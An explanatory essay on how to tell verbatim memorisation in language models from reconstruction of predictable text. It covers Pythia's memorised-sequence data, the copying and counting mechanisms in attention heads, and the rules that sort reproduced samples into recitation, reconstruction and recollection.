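# Separating verbatim recitation from reconstruction of predictable text in language models

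## Why exact reproduction does not prove that a text was stored

Verbatim memorisation is the tendency of a language model to output passages of its training data word for word. Researchers usually detect it with a completion test, in which they give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it generates the rest exactly. A model can pass this test because its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, store the passage. It can also pass without having stored the passage if the opening makes the rest predictable.

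*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes two samples that show the difference between recitation and reconstruction. Pythia, a family of openly released language models, reproduces both from its training data. One is a passage from the New American Standard Bible in which Paul lists the sinners who will not inherit the kingdom of God. The other is a list of numbers, "181 182 183" and so on up to 202. Each sample is 64 tokens long, a token being a word or a piece of one. A sample counts as reproduced if the model, given the first 32 tokens, generates the other 32 without an error. Prashanth and colleagues counted 175 duplicates of the Bible passage in the training data and 2 of the number list.

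The Bible passage and the number list are both labelled "memorised", but the label is better supported for the Bible passage. Its opening does not determine which sinners Paul names next, or in what order, so a model that gets them all right has very probably stored them, and it had 175 copies to learn from. The number list is so predictable that a child could finish it without having seen it before.

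### The completion test

Language models process text as tokens, which are integer codes for common strings of characters. Pythia's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often, so a frequent word gets one token and a rare name gets several. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that 50 tokens average 127 characters, or 25 words, for an earlier family of models trained on the same corpus.

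Given a string of tokens as a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole continuation y of ℓ tokens after a prompt p is the product of the single steps:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1})

Perplexity is q(y | p) raised to the power −1/ℓ, which turns this product into an average per token. A continuation the model treats as certain has perplexity 1, and one in which every token has a probability of one half has perplexity 2. Low perplexity means that the text was predictable to the model, for whatever reason. A list of rising numbers and a verse repeated 175 times in training can both have low perplexity, so perplexity alone does not distinguish them.

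The test generates text from these probabilities by greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token to the prompt. The same prompt then always yields the same output, so one run per passage is enough. However, the output does not show how probable the passage was. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the extreme example of a 50-token continuation in which the first token has a probability of 99% and each of the other 49 is the most probable choice at only 1%. Greedy decoding outputs this continuation every time, although its total probability is 9.9 × 10⁻⁹⁹.

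The Pythia studies take their definition of memorisation from Carlini and colleagues. It splits a training passage into a prefix of k tokens and the suffix that follows. The suffix counts as extractable if the model, given the prefix, generates it exactly under greedy decoding. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the first four words with that number, the sequence is extractable with four words of context. In the Pythia work k is 32, the suffix also has 32 tokens, and a sequence that passes is 32-extractable. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call this "discoverable" memorisation and keep "extractable" for text that an adversary can draw out without access to the training data.)

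Under the definition, a match counts whatever its cause. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with a deliberately absurd procedure. They pasted passages into the prompt of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, and told it to repeat them. They tested 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model reproduced both sets at equal rates. They also searched for short prompts that would make another model, Llama 2 13B, output a given sentence. The search worked for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about the shots you don't take, and also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended.

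Even an ordinary prefix from training data can help a model reproduce text it has not stored. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 prefixes from a corpus it had not trained on, and it still completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the corpus completed 40%. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted passages from a training set, trained a new model from scratch and found that it still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. As a precaution, Nasr and colleagues had already excluded low-entropy output, such as lists of numbers, from their count.

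The deleted passages also show why "the model was never trained on this text" needs a careful definition. When Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a few of the passages that the new model still completed, they found that each had near-duplicates the exact filter had missed. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a sequence as a member of the training data if the data contain it or anything within a chosen distance of it, and as a non-member otherwise. Under this definition, a passage that differs from a training text only in its spacing is a member, because the model was trained on its content.

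There are still reasonable arguments for trusting the completion test. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* treats memorisation as the simplest explanation when greedy decoding reproduces known training data. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation research, accept that a correct answer does not reveal whether the model recalled it or inferred it, but they think inference is unlikely for things like social security numbers or long verbatim passages. Both arguments depend on the text being hard to guess. The number list, unlike the Bible passage, is easy to guess, so a successful completion is good evidence of memorisation only after someone has ruled out that the text was easy to continue.

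A failed completion is also weak evidence that the model did not store the text. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of the sequences in their evaluation set from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450 tokens. Much of the stored text appeared only with a longer prompt, so a test with 32 tokens will miss some of it.

### Pythia, the Pile and the list of memorised sequences

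Most of the research on this question uses the Pythia models because their training data are public. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained them all on their data in the same known order. They also released 154 checkpoints (saved states from different moments of training) for each model, and a script that reconstructs exactly which text the model had been trained on by each checkpoint.

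Pythia's training data come from the Pile, a corpus of 825 GiB of mostly English text. According to *The Pile* (2021), it combines 22 sources, including web pages, patent texts, video subtitles and Wikipedia, and one full pass through the corpus repeats some of the better sources up to three times. Each size of Pythia exists in two versions, one trained on the original Pile and one on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed.

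In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) ran the 32-token test over this data and published the sequences that passed. Pythia models are trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the test covered only the first 64 tokens of each, about 3% of the data. Running a text through a model takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so testing every token at the seven checkpoints they examined would have taken more computation than training the models. The largest model had memorised 1.62% of the sequences, and its counterpart trained on deduplicated data had memorised slightly fewer. The published list contains only the 32-extractable samples at the start of a training sequence, although later papers describe it as containing all those in the Pile.

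Even so, it was a large advance on what researchers had before. The first extraction study on GPT-2 had to check the model's outputs by hand with a search engine and verified about 600 memorised examples. Carlini and colleagues had the training data, but they estimated that a complete test of their largest model would take over 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they used samples of about 50,000 sequences instead. Prashanth and colleagues report figures that add up to almost 1.9 million memorised sequences for the 12-billion-parameter model trained on deduplicated data. They sorted these into recitation, reconstruction and recollection, and even the smallest category contained tens of thousands of sequences. Because the training corpus, the Pile, is public, they could also compare the memorised sequences with a random 3% of it and count how often each one occurs. *Beyond Frequency*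 (2025), which reused the released data, points out that LLaMA, Mistral and DeepSeek are not this transparent.

### Why short passages recur after deduplication

The duplicate counts in the opening example, such as 175 for one passage, may look odd, since Prashanth and colleagues studied models trained on deduplicated data.

Removing duplicate documents can leave repeated passages in the training data. The developers of Pythia compared whole documents using MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, which estimates what share of their combined content two documents have in common, and set the threshold at 0.87. Suppose two web pages contain 1,000 distinct word groups each and share 60 of them because both quote the same verse. The overlap is 60 out of 1,940, about 3%, so both pages stay. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a paper on building training sets, lists documents with much unique text but also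 massively repeated boilerplate as a separate kind of duplicate. Removing the repeated text requires a search inside documents. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) offers an exact-substring search to complement its near-duplicate search over documents. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists Pythia among the corpora whose makers looked for near-duplicate documents, and reports that the makers of some other corpora used the exact-substring search to remove repeated strings of at least 50 tokens.

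Scripture, software licences and web page templates remain in large numbers in the deduplicated corpus. One memorised piece of programming documentation, a list of standard Java methods, has a duplicate count of 18,963. The deduplicated corpus is also smaller, at 207 billion tokens, but the developers kept the training length at 300 billion, so training made about one and a half passes through it. The models were therefore trained twice on roughly half of the text, even where it occurs only once in the corpus.

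Prashanth and colleagues count how many 32-token windows in the training sequences exactly match the 32-token suffix. Some memorised texts in their examples have a count of 1, so the count presumably includes the passage itself, and the number list, with a count of 2, would occur only one other time. The same numbers separated by commas would not add to the count, nor would any other counting sequence, and the Pile must contain a great many of these. A low count therefore shows that this exact string was rare in the training data, but the pattern behind it may have been among the most common.

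### What depends on the distinction

Privacy and copyright claims depend most directly on whether a model stored a text or predicted it. If a model outputs a person's phone number, the harm is that it kept the number, perhaps after seeing it only once, whereas a model that continues a column of consecutive numbers discloses nothing. In copyright disputes the question is whether a model holds a copy of a work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, starts from the observation that models memorise only some of their training data, with estimates between 0.1% and 10% of sequences. Counting predictable text as stored inflates such figures. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises an analysis of books for including matches as short as five words in its totals. A model could produce a phrase like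 "two cups on the table" because it stored a particular book or because it predicts English well. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the analysis claimed that between 20% and 51% of the book was memorised, although no output for those combinations contained a matching span of more than 20 words. The critics add that researchers in the field consider a false claim of memorisation far worse than a missed one.

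The 32-token test also causes a problem for the study of generalisation, the ability to handle text that was not in the training data. A model that completes "181 182 183" has learned to count, but the test classifies the correct completion as memorisation. A plot of memorised sequences against model size or training time therefore includes some generalisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) makes a related criticism of the extractability definition, that it can misclassify statistically common sequences.

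Other studies, such as *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), look for the parts of the network that produce memorised text. These experiments start with a set of memorised passages. If the set contains many number lists and repeated phrases, they may instead find the parts that count and copy. Switching those parts off would then damage counting and copying without removing any stored passage.

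### Storage as a matter of degree

The completion test gives a yes or no result, but a single passage can mix recitation and reconstruction. Another example from Prashanth and colleagues is a passage in the Book of Revelation that lists the tribes of Israel (Simeon, Levi, Issachar and so on) and assigns 12,000 people to each in the same words. After two or three tribes, the number and the words around it are predictable from the pattern, but the names are not. A model that reproduces the passage exactly must have stored the order of the tribes but could have inferred nearly everything else.

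A graded score records partial matches, but it does not show how much of the matching text was stored. In their memorisation study, Biderman and colleagues define such a score as the share of suffix tokens that match the original at the same position, so 32 matches out of 32 give a score of 1. In their invented example, the true text after "The patient name is" runs "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States", and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". Seven of ten tokens match, including the full stop, yet the model got the first name, the sex and the country wrong. Most of the matching words are ones that any fluent model might supply.

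Far more sequences score exactly 1 with the 12-billion-parameter model than would if the model had a constant chance of getting each further token right. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a typical memorised sequence continues well beyond the 32 tokens of the test. But models memorise sequences gradually during training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracks single tokens through the training of Pythia and finds that a large fraction of the memorised ones are already extractable before step 20,000 of 143,000, while the sequences pass the strict test over all 32 tokens only later.

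## How a model continues a pattern it has never seen

A model that has not memorized a list beginning "181 182 183" has to work out each new number from the ones in the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the computations inside trained networks, have found two operations that can perform much of this task. One copies a token that followed the same text earlier in the prompt. The other produces the next item in a familiar sequence, such as the numbers or the days of the week.

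Both operations take place in attention heads. Pythia and similar models are transformers, which represent every token in the prompt as a vector and update these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, and adds information from the heavily weighted positions to the current vector. Researchers say the head "attends" to those positions. Most transformers also have MLPs, blocks that process each position separately. The model uses the final vector to compute a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

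### Copying from earlier in the prompt

An induction head completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever tokens A and B are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works together with a second head in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the sequence ABCAB as an example:

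1. At the position of C, the earlier head adds the information that the preceding token was B.
2. At the second B, the induction head compares the current token with this information at all earlier positions and finds a match at C.
3. The induction head attends to C and raises its logit, which makes C the likely next token.

A single head could not do this because it would have no information about what came before C, so ordinary one-layer models do not form induction heads.

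Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test in which the model sees a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. A head passes if, during the repetition, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. In ordinary text, a head might also do well by attending to any earlier word that would fit the sentence, but this doesn't work on random tokens. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses the same kind of prompt, partly to avoid the influence of normal token statistics. A random sequence has also almost certainly never occurred in the training data, so a model that repeats it exactly is using the prompt rather than a stored copy.

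Prashanth and colleagues print a memorised sample in which a garbled line in capitals about "the dirty birds" appears a little over twice in 64 tokens. The 32-token prefix contains the full line and the start of its repetition, so an induction head could produce the whole suffix.

Matching a single token is often not enough to predict the next one. In "the cat sat on the mat, the cat sat on the", both "cat" and "mat" have already followed "the", so a model has to match "on the" to predict "mat". In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple rule based mainly on single-token matches. This preserved about 65% of the head's benefit, and adding two-token matches preserved another 10%.

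The 2022 evidence that models depend on these heads was strong only for small models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters through training and measured how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads appeared in the same window. A one-layer model showed this jump only after the researchers changed its architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token. When the researchers switched off the induction heads in small models without MLPs, almost all of the advantage disappeared. They did not run this experiment on their large models, and they called the evidence there correlational.

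Later experiments extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest matching scores damages learning from examples in the prompt much more than removing random heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers switched off all induction heads while the models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to use the pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

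Models also copy in more than one way. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by their meaning. When they switched off the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise copy verbatim. A paraphrase fails the completion test, so the token-level heads matter most for exact repetition.

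### Counting

Copying cannot produce a number that has not yet appeared in the prompt. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that can, because they turn an item in an ordered series into the next item. The researchers collected tokens from eight series, including the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, weekdays, months and letters. They then calculated from the model's weights what each head would output if it attended only to one of these tokens:

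logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_E turns the token into a vector, and MLP₀ is the first MLP. W_OV is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it attends to, and W_U converts the result into logits. A head passes the test on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other weekday. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens.

They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but GPT-2 Large does not have one. In Pythia-1.4B, the top head's score is eight times the next-highest.

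The calculation shows what a head can do, but not whether the model relies on it. Gould and colleagues therefore collected 64 prompts in which the next token continues a numbered list, such as the reference number after "[9]". In all 64, removing the successor head's direct contribution lowered the correct answer's logit more than removing any other head's. The prompts come from the Pile, so Pythia was trained on this kind of text and might have stored some of it. The calculation from the weights avoids this problem because it uses no passages.

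The same head also does other things. In random excerpts from the Pile, succession accounted for about 38% of its measured benefit, and some of the rest came from completing acronyms. Switching the head off in an experiment would therefore affect more than counting.

The heads use a fairly general representation of order. Gould and colleagues found directions in the model's vectors that correspond to the last digit of a number. The direction for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second" and "February". When they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, the successor head output "eighth". This is hard to explain if the model has only memorised a list of neighbouring pairs. However, the same edits did not work for weekdays or letters, so this account is incomplete.

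*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found the same ability in three open models but mixed evidence about the mechanism. When asked to continue five-item series of days, months, ordinals or numbers, Pythia 1B got 78.8% right, OLMo 1B 80.5% and OLMoE 1B-7B 76.3%. The study then searched for successor heads by where they attend. In the two OLMo models, the top candidates attended mostly to the latest item in the series, consistent with the 2023 account. The top candidate in Pythia 1B gave 91% of its attention to the token before that item and only 7% to the item itself. Pythia 1B may therefore organise counting differently, but because the search selected heads by their attention, the head it picked may not be the one that does the counting.

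### Filling a template token by token

A model continues a template by copying the fixed wording and counting in one slot. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of a 16-entry list that runs from "28-63" to "28-78". If each entry takes four tokens (a comma, "28", a hyphen and the second number), the list fills the 64-token sample exactly, and the suffix starts after "28-70".

Take the shorter prompt "28-63, 28-64, 28-65, 28-". The next five tokens could arise as follows:

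| Next token | Token just before it | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | - | Counting on from 65, the last number in this slot |
| , | 66 | Approximate copying: a comma followed the earlier numbers in this slot |
| 28 | , | Exact copying |
| - | 28 | Exact copying |
| 67 | - | Counting on from 66 |

This account is an inference from separate studies of copying and counting, which did not trace this list through a network. The third and fourth tokens are easy to predict because the same pairs of tokens have already occurred three times. The number and the comma need more explanation.

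Exact copying gives the wrong number. The hyphen has preceded 63, 64 and 65, so an induction head raises their logits. For the model to predict 66, a successor head has to attend to 65, three positions before the hyphen, and its effect has to outweigh the copying. If it attended to the nearer number, 28, it would promote 29. Gould and colleagues give an example in which a successor head does attend to an earlier number in this way. A text cites reference "B2", continues for a sentence, and then opens another citation with "B", which the head helps to complete with 3. They explain what the head does with the number it attends to, but not how it finds the right one.

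*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the induction circuit can add a small constant to every count of exact matches, which revises the view that induction heads only count such matches. This technique, called smoothing, comes from older language models. Without it, 63, 64 and 65 would each get a third of the probability after "28-", and 66 would get none. Smoothing makes 66 possible, but no more likely than any other token that has not yet followed the hyphen, so the model still needs to count up from 65 to predict it.

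Exact copying can't predict the comma after 66 because the prompt contains no earlier 66 to match. The model has to treat 66 as similar to 63, 64 and 65. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that can match by similarity. They wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, even when the words were different. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes separate "symbolic induction heads", which continue sequences of abstract variables instead of literal tokens. Such a head could in principle represent the list as "fixed number, hyphen, changing number, comma" and predict which kind of token comes next.

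If each entry takes four tokens, the 32-token suffix contains 24 tokens of fixed wording and 8 counted numbers. A model has to get all eight numbers right to complete the suffix. If it got each one right 78.8% of the time, which is Pythia 1B's accuracy on five-item series, and the steps were independent, it would complete the suffix only about 15% of the time. Real accuracy on a long, regular list is probably higher, since the prefix shows eight entries instead of five. Still, a model can fail to complete a suffix that a human reader would find fully predictable.

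### Where copying and counting are not enough

The successor-head test covered only numbers that are single tokens. If a tokeniser splits 28463 into "28" and "463", the model can copy the first piece and count in the second, as in the template above. This stops working at 28999, where the next number is "29" followed by "000". The model must already have taken account of the 999 when it writes "29", before it reaches the second piece. Byte-pair encoding can make counting harder still, since a common number such as 2000 may be a single token while a neighbouring number is two.

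Carries are difficult even when each number is a single token. The step from 65 to 66 changes only the last digit, but 69 to 70 also changes the tens, and 99 to 100 adds a digit. The last-digit directions that Gould and colleagues found do not specify the tens. When they edited the vector for 35 so that its last digit became 3, the successor head ranked a number in the forties above one in the thirties. They attribute this to a general bias of the heads towards larger numbers. Their test included the carries up to 200, but a head needs to pass for only half of the tokens, so it could qualify while failing at every multiple of ten. Pythia gets some carries right. In the list from 181 to 202, it had to generate the second half, which includes the step from 199 to 200, although it could also have learned that step from a copy in the training data.

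A model can continue a list with two counters by simple counting if both go up by one. In a code sample from Prashanth and colleagues, the label XMM3 goes with the number 28, XMM4 with 29 and XMM5 with 30, so each number is one more than the last one in its slot. In "3: 15, 4: 20, 5: 25, 6:", the second counter goes up by five, and a successor head that attended to 25 would promote 26. To get 30, the model has to find the difference and add it, which successor heads don't do. The rule that Prashanth and colleagues use to detect templates accepts any constant step, so it also covers lists that copying and simple counting cannot complete. Other lists, such as page and line numbers, have a slow counter that moves only when a fast one starts again. These are predictable only if the prefix shows how many lines a page has.

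Finally, a pattern can end inside the suffix. Nothing in "28-63, 28-64, 28-65" shows that the list will stop at 28-75 and be followed by a sentence, so a model that relies on the pattern will write 28-76 and fail the test. Olsson and colleagues observed a similar error with the opening of *Harry Potter*. After induction heads formed, the model got worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

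These errors help identify stored text. If the original list leaves out 28-74 and the model does too, copying and counting cannot explain the match, so the model has very probably stored at least that omission.

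## Rules that sort reproduced text into recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model can use copying or counting to complete a passage it has not stored. Finding such passages among almost 1.9 million reproduced sequences requires rules that a program can apply. Prashanth and colleagues developed theirs in a project at EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia. On the project's page, *Semantic Memorization*, the group conjectures that too many of the sequences the completion test counts as memorised are harmless.

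Prashanth and colleagues named their three classes after everyday descriptions of human memory. People recite quotations they have encountered many times, reconstruct a passage by remembering its general pattern and filling in the gaps, and sometimes recollect a fragment after a single exposure. For a language model, the names refer to properties of the text and the training data, not to how the model produced the text.

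Together they form a short decision procedure, which Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, draw as a tree:

1. Given the first 32 tokens of the sample, does the model generate the next 32 exactly? If not, the sample counts as non-memorised.
2. Does the suffix have more than 5 duplicates in the training data? If so, this is recitation.
3. Is the sample a repeating or incrementing template? If so, this is reconstruction.
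4. If none of these applies, this is recollection.

Four of the samples that Prashanth and colleagues print, all of which the model reproduced, come out as follows:

| Sample | Duplicates | Template? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's list of sinners | 175 | Irrelevant | Recitation |
| The tribes of Israel | 7 | Irrelevant | Recitation |
| The numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 | Yes | Reconstruction |
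| A legal text on child custody with numbered paragraphs | 2 | No | Recollection |

Prashanth and colleagues apply the same rules to text that no model has memorised. They call any sequence with at least 6 duplicates a recitation candidate, and count it as recited if it also passes the completion test. They can then ask why a model memorises some candidates and not others.

A sample counts as recitation if it has many copies and as reconstruction if it has a recognisable pattern. Recollection covers every sample where the program found neither, including any whose copies or pattern it missed.

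### Choosing the duplicate threshold

The duplicate question requires an exact count over the whole corpus. Comparing every suffix with every stretch of training text token by token would take far too long, so the program first computes a hash, a single number that summarises the 32 tokens c₁ to c₃₂:

H = (c₁ + c₂·P + c₃·P² + … + c₃₂·P³¹) mod M, where P = 60,013 and M = 10¹⁸ + 3

It hashes every suffix and every 32-token window in the training data, and keeps the windows whose hash matches that of a suffix. Different windows can share a hash by accident, so EleutherAI's released code compares the remaining candidates directly. The count does not depend on the prefix.

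Prashanth and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at perplexity. For each duplicate count, they compared the perplexities of sequences that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised with those of sequences it had not. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of memorised sequences with perplexity x, and Q(x) is the share of non-memorised sequences with that perplexity. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose that perplexity is either low or high, and that 90% of the memorised sequences have low perplexity but only 10% of the others do. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If 80% of the non-memorised sequences also had low perplexity, the divergence would fall to about 0.04, and perplexity would not help much to predict whether the model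 memorised a sequence.

In the Pythia data, the divergence between the two distributions is highest for sequences with 6 duplicates, and the distributions are almost the same for highly duplicated sequences. This is plausibly because all such text is predictable to the model after so many copies, including passages that fail the test because the model gets one token out of 32 wrong. Prashanth and colleagues set the boundary at the peak because the relationship between perplexity, memorisation and duplicate count differs before and after it.

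Perplexity separates memorised from non-memorised text best at exactly 6 duplicates, even though sequences with that many duplicates count as recitation. This peak in the curve does not show that a different process takes over at the sixth copy. It also comes from one model and one corpus, and could fall at a different count for others.

Some independent evidence supports a boundary in this region. Prashanth and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for each class to predict whether Pythia would memorise a candidate. The inputs included perplexity, token frequency and duplicate count. Additional duplicates made memorisation more likely for recollection candidates but had almost no effect on recitation candidates. Moving the threshold to more than 1 or more than 10 duplicates did not generally improve the predictions. A threshold of 5 is therefore defensible,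 though they tested few alternatives.

### How the template detector works

Prashanth and colleagues define a template as a stereotyped pattern with a single logical continuation. Their detector covers only two kinds. A repeating template repeats a short sequence, as in "Go Go Go". An incrementing template contains numbers that change by a constant amount between fixed separators, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".

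To find incrementing templates, the detector takes these steps:

1. Split the text at spaces and line breaks.
2. Convert numbers written in other bases to decimal, so that 0xf1 becomes 241, and remove escape sequences (codes for special characters).
3. Within each string, separate digits from everything else. Digits joined by a full stop, as in 3.5, remain one number.
4. Reject the text if it contains fewer than three numbers.
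5. Try every period length p, from 1 up to about half the number of pieces.
6. For each position within the period, collect every p-th piece. If the pieces are text, they must all be identical. If they are numbers, they must form an arithmetic progression, meaning that the difference between neighbours is constant. A mixture of text and numbers fails.
7. Accept the text if every position passes for the same p. It is incrementing if at least one position has a difference other than zero.

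The list that runs from "28-63" to "28-78" passes. The sample begins with a comma, so splitting at spaces gives ",", "28-63,", "28-64," and so on. Separating the digits turns these strings into 64 pieces:

, | 28 | - | 63 | , | 28 | - | 64 | , | 28 | - | 65 | …

The list contains far more than three numbers, so the detector starts trying periods. The first three fail at the first position:

| Period | Pieces at the first position | Result |
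|---|---|---|
| 1 | , 28 - 63 … | Mixture of text and numbers |
| 2 | , - , - … | Text that changes |
| 3 | , 63 - 28 … | Mixture of text and numbers |

With a period of 4, all positions pass:

| Position | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | , … | Constant text |
| 2 | 28 28 28 … | Difference of 0 |
| 3 | - - - … | Constant text |
| 4 | 63 64 65 … 78 | Difference of 1 |

The fourth position makes the list an incrementing template. If the original text had left out 28-74, this position would go from 73 to 75, and the list would correctly fail to qualify as one.

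For repeating templates, the detector splits the text into single characters and applies the same test. The garbled line about "the dirty birds" recurs roughly every 60 characters in a sample of about 150, so the detector finds a period that fits. Because the test works on characters, a sample can stop in the middle of a word, as this one does, without breaking the pattern.

The written rule can also accept text that is not predictable. It allows a period almost half as long as the text, which leaves only two pieces at most positions in the period, and any two numbers form an arithmetic progression. For example, the invented text "On 3 March the shop sold 41 loaves. On 9 March the shop sold 12 loaves. On" passes with a period of eight pieces, because the date goes up by 6 and the number of loaves goes down by 29. Yet a model that correctly produced the 12 could not have worked it out from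 the first sentence. A real sample would need longer sentences to fill 64 tokens, but it would pass in the same way.

The printed samples confirm that two values can be enough. In one code sample that Prashanth and colleagues class as reconstruction, the file names go from "file3" to "file4" and the sample ends before a third name. This list does count upwards, but the detector would need at least three values to distinguish it from a pair of unrelated numbers.

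### Number lists with many copies

The duplicate rule applies first, so the template rule is never applied to text with more than 5 duplicates. The eight reconstructed samples that Prashanth and colleagues print all have duplicate counts between 1 and 4.

This order particularly affects number lists. Page numbers, calendars and numbered lines of code count up from 1, so the exact tokens for "33 34 35" and so on may well occur more than 5 times in the Pile. The procedure would then class such a list as recitation, although a model can complete it by counting. The list from 181 to 202 would change class with four more copies, even if the model completed it the same way.

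A model may still have stored a list that it saw thousands of times. The duplicate count shows that it had the chance, but a model could also produce a predictable list without storing it. The number of reconstructed samples is therefore best read as a lower bound on the number of reproduced templates, apart from occasional false positives.

The undercount could be large relative to the class, because there are far more recited samples than reconstructed ones (about 1.57 million against 55,000 for the 12-billion-parameter model). If just 4% of the recited samples were templates, they would outnumber the whole reconstruction class. Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to assign samples to classes from the attention patterns inside Pythia. About 4% of the networks' predictions for recited samples were reconstruction. This is a rough indication that an undercount of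 that size is possible, but some of these predictions may be errors, so the figure doesn't establish how many recited samples are templates.

Dentan and colleagues also tested the reverse order, with the template question before the duplicate question. They scored each order by the F1 score of the class that the networks recognised least well. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a network finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. Reversing the questions raised this score only from 64.7% to 65.2%. However, the networks received equal numbers of samples from each class, so the test cannot show whether the reversal would greatly enlarge the small reconstruction class.

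Researchers who need clean examples of recitation for an experiment can run the template detector on every sample and leave out any that is both highly duplicated and a template.

### Patterns that the detector misses

Some of the clearest patterns in the printed samples count as recollection. One such sample, a piece of C++ code with a duplicate count of 2, defines a function called mode_custom_5, which returns item 5 of a list, and then an otherwise identical function called mode_custom_6, which returns item 6. A model could write most of the second definition by copying the first and adding one to the number.

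Another recollected sample defines memory positions for a processor. It pairs a label containing Q3 with the number 3, and the next line begins with a label containing Q4. This closely resembles the list from XMM3 to XMM5, which Prashanth and colleagues class as reconstruction. They acknowledge that recollected code consists largely of templating patterns that don't strictly combine incrementing and repetition.

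Taken literally, the written steps would reject the XMM list too, so they do not explain why it passes and the other list fails. The XMM sample starts partway through a label, with "XMM", and ends partway through another, with "DBG_". The two complete labels between them have "DBG_CTX_EX_PART_FLAG_XMM" before the number. With the only period that fits the rest of the list, all four strings fall at the same position, but they are not identical. The program presumably treats incomplete text at the edges differently from the published description.

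The rule also misses other predictable sequences. It allows numbers to change but not words, so "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" fails, although successor heads can continue lists of weekdays. A list of page and line numbers fails when the page number changes, because a sequence such as 28, 28, 29 has no constant difference. A series that doubles at each step fails for the same reason. A reader can see how these lists continue, though a model may or may not be able to complete them.

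Lists of names are harder to classify. Dentan and colleagues give an example from a build file for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers. Each line contains the same long path except for one word, which changes from a name ending in "ificates" to "coordination" and then to "core". The sample has exactly 5 duplicates, just too few for recitation, and it counts as recollection because the detector misses the pattern. Dentan and colleagues think it clearly belongs under reconstruction.

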